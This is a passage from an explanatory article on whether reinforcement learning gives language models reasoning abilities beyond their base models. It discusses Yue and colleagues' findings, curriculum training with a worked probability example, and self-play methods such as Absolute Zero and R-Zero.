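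A model can guess a numerical answer correctly after faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems the original model had solved. On 24 of 25 grade-school problems, and on five of six AIME problems they could judge, at least one response reached the correct answer through valid reasoning. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

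They conclude that the reasoning abilities of the trained models come from the original models and are "bounded by" them. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, did add new ways of reasoning, probably because the weaker model wouldn't have produced those answers itself.

### Can reinforcement learning go further?

The evidence is strong for the models that Yue and colleagues studied, but these were mostly small open models and didn't include R1-Zero. The researchers also think that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit.

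*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model when the training problems come in a planned order, called a curriculum. A simplified calculation shows why order could matter. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so a group of 16 attempts will almost never earn a reward. But if training starts with five-step problems, the model will succeed once in 32 attempts, and about 40% of groups of 16 will contain at least one success. If this practice raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve 36% of the 20-step problems.

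In this example, the base model could perform every step but could not, in practice, produce the complete solution. Whether reinforcement learning created a new ability depends on whether we count the steps or the whole solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. They therefore limited their tests to realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

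By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures, and it seems unlikely that a base model would have found those proofs in a thousand attempts. But those systems also used long searches and many cooperating copies, so we can't tell from their success how much reinforcement learning contributed.

Reinforcement learning builds on a model's early successes, so it has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied this kind of training to a range of base models, found that the training fails if the problems are too hard for the base model to explore.

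### Removing the human questions

R1-Zero trained without worked solutions, but people had still written many of its questions and supplied the correct answers. Absolute Zero, a method from 2025, tries to do without those questions and answers too. A single model invents small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. For example, it might write a short program and an input, then predict the output. Running the program gives the correct answer. The model also earns a reward for inventing puzzles that it solves only some of the time, so the puzzles tend to get harder as it improves, much like an opponent in self-play.

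R-Zero, another method from 2025, uses two copies of a model, one to write questions and the other to answer them. It has no program to check the answers, so it treats the most common answer as correct. This is riskier than rewarding the winner of a Go game, because a model that repeatedly makes the same mistake will be rewarded for it.

The claim that both methods use "zero data" applies only to the reinforcement learning. The models had already been pretrained on human text, which in Absolute Zero's case included a great deal of code. They had trained on many programs, puzzles and explanations before generating any of their own.

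Reinforcement learning would be much harder for a language model that started from random weights, as AlphaGo Zero did. Even a random game of Go has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first games. A language model with random weights produces gibberish, which almost never contains a working program or a correct answer, so there would be almost nothing to reward. After pretraining on human text, some of the model's attempts succeed.
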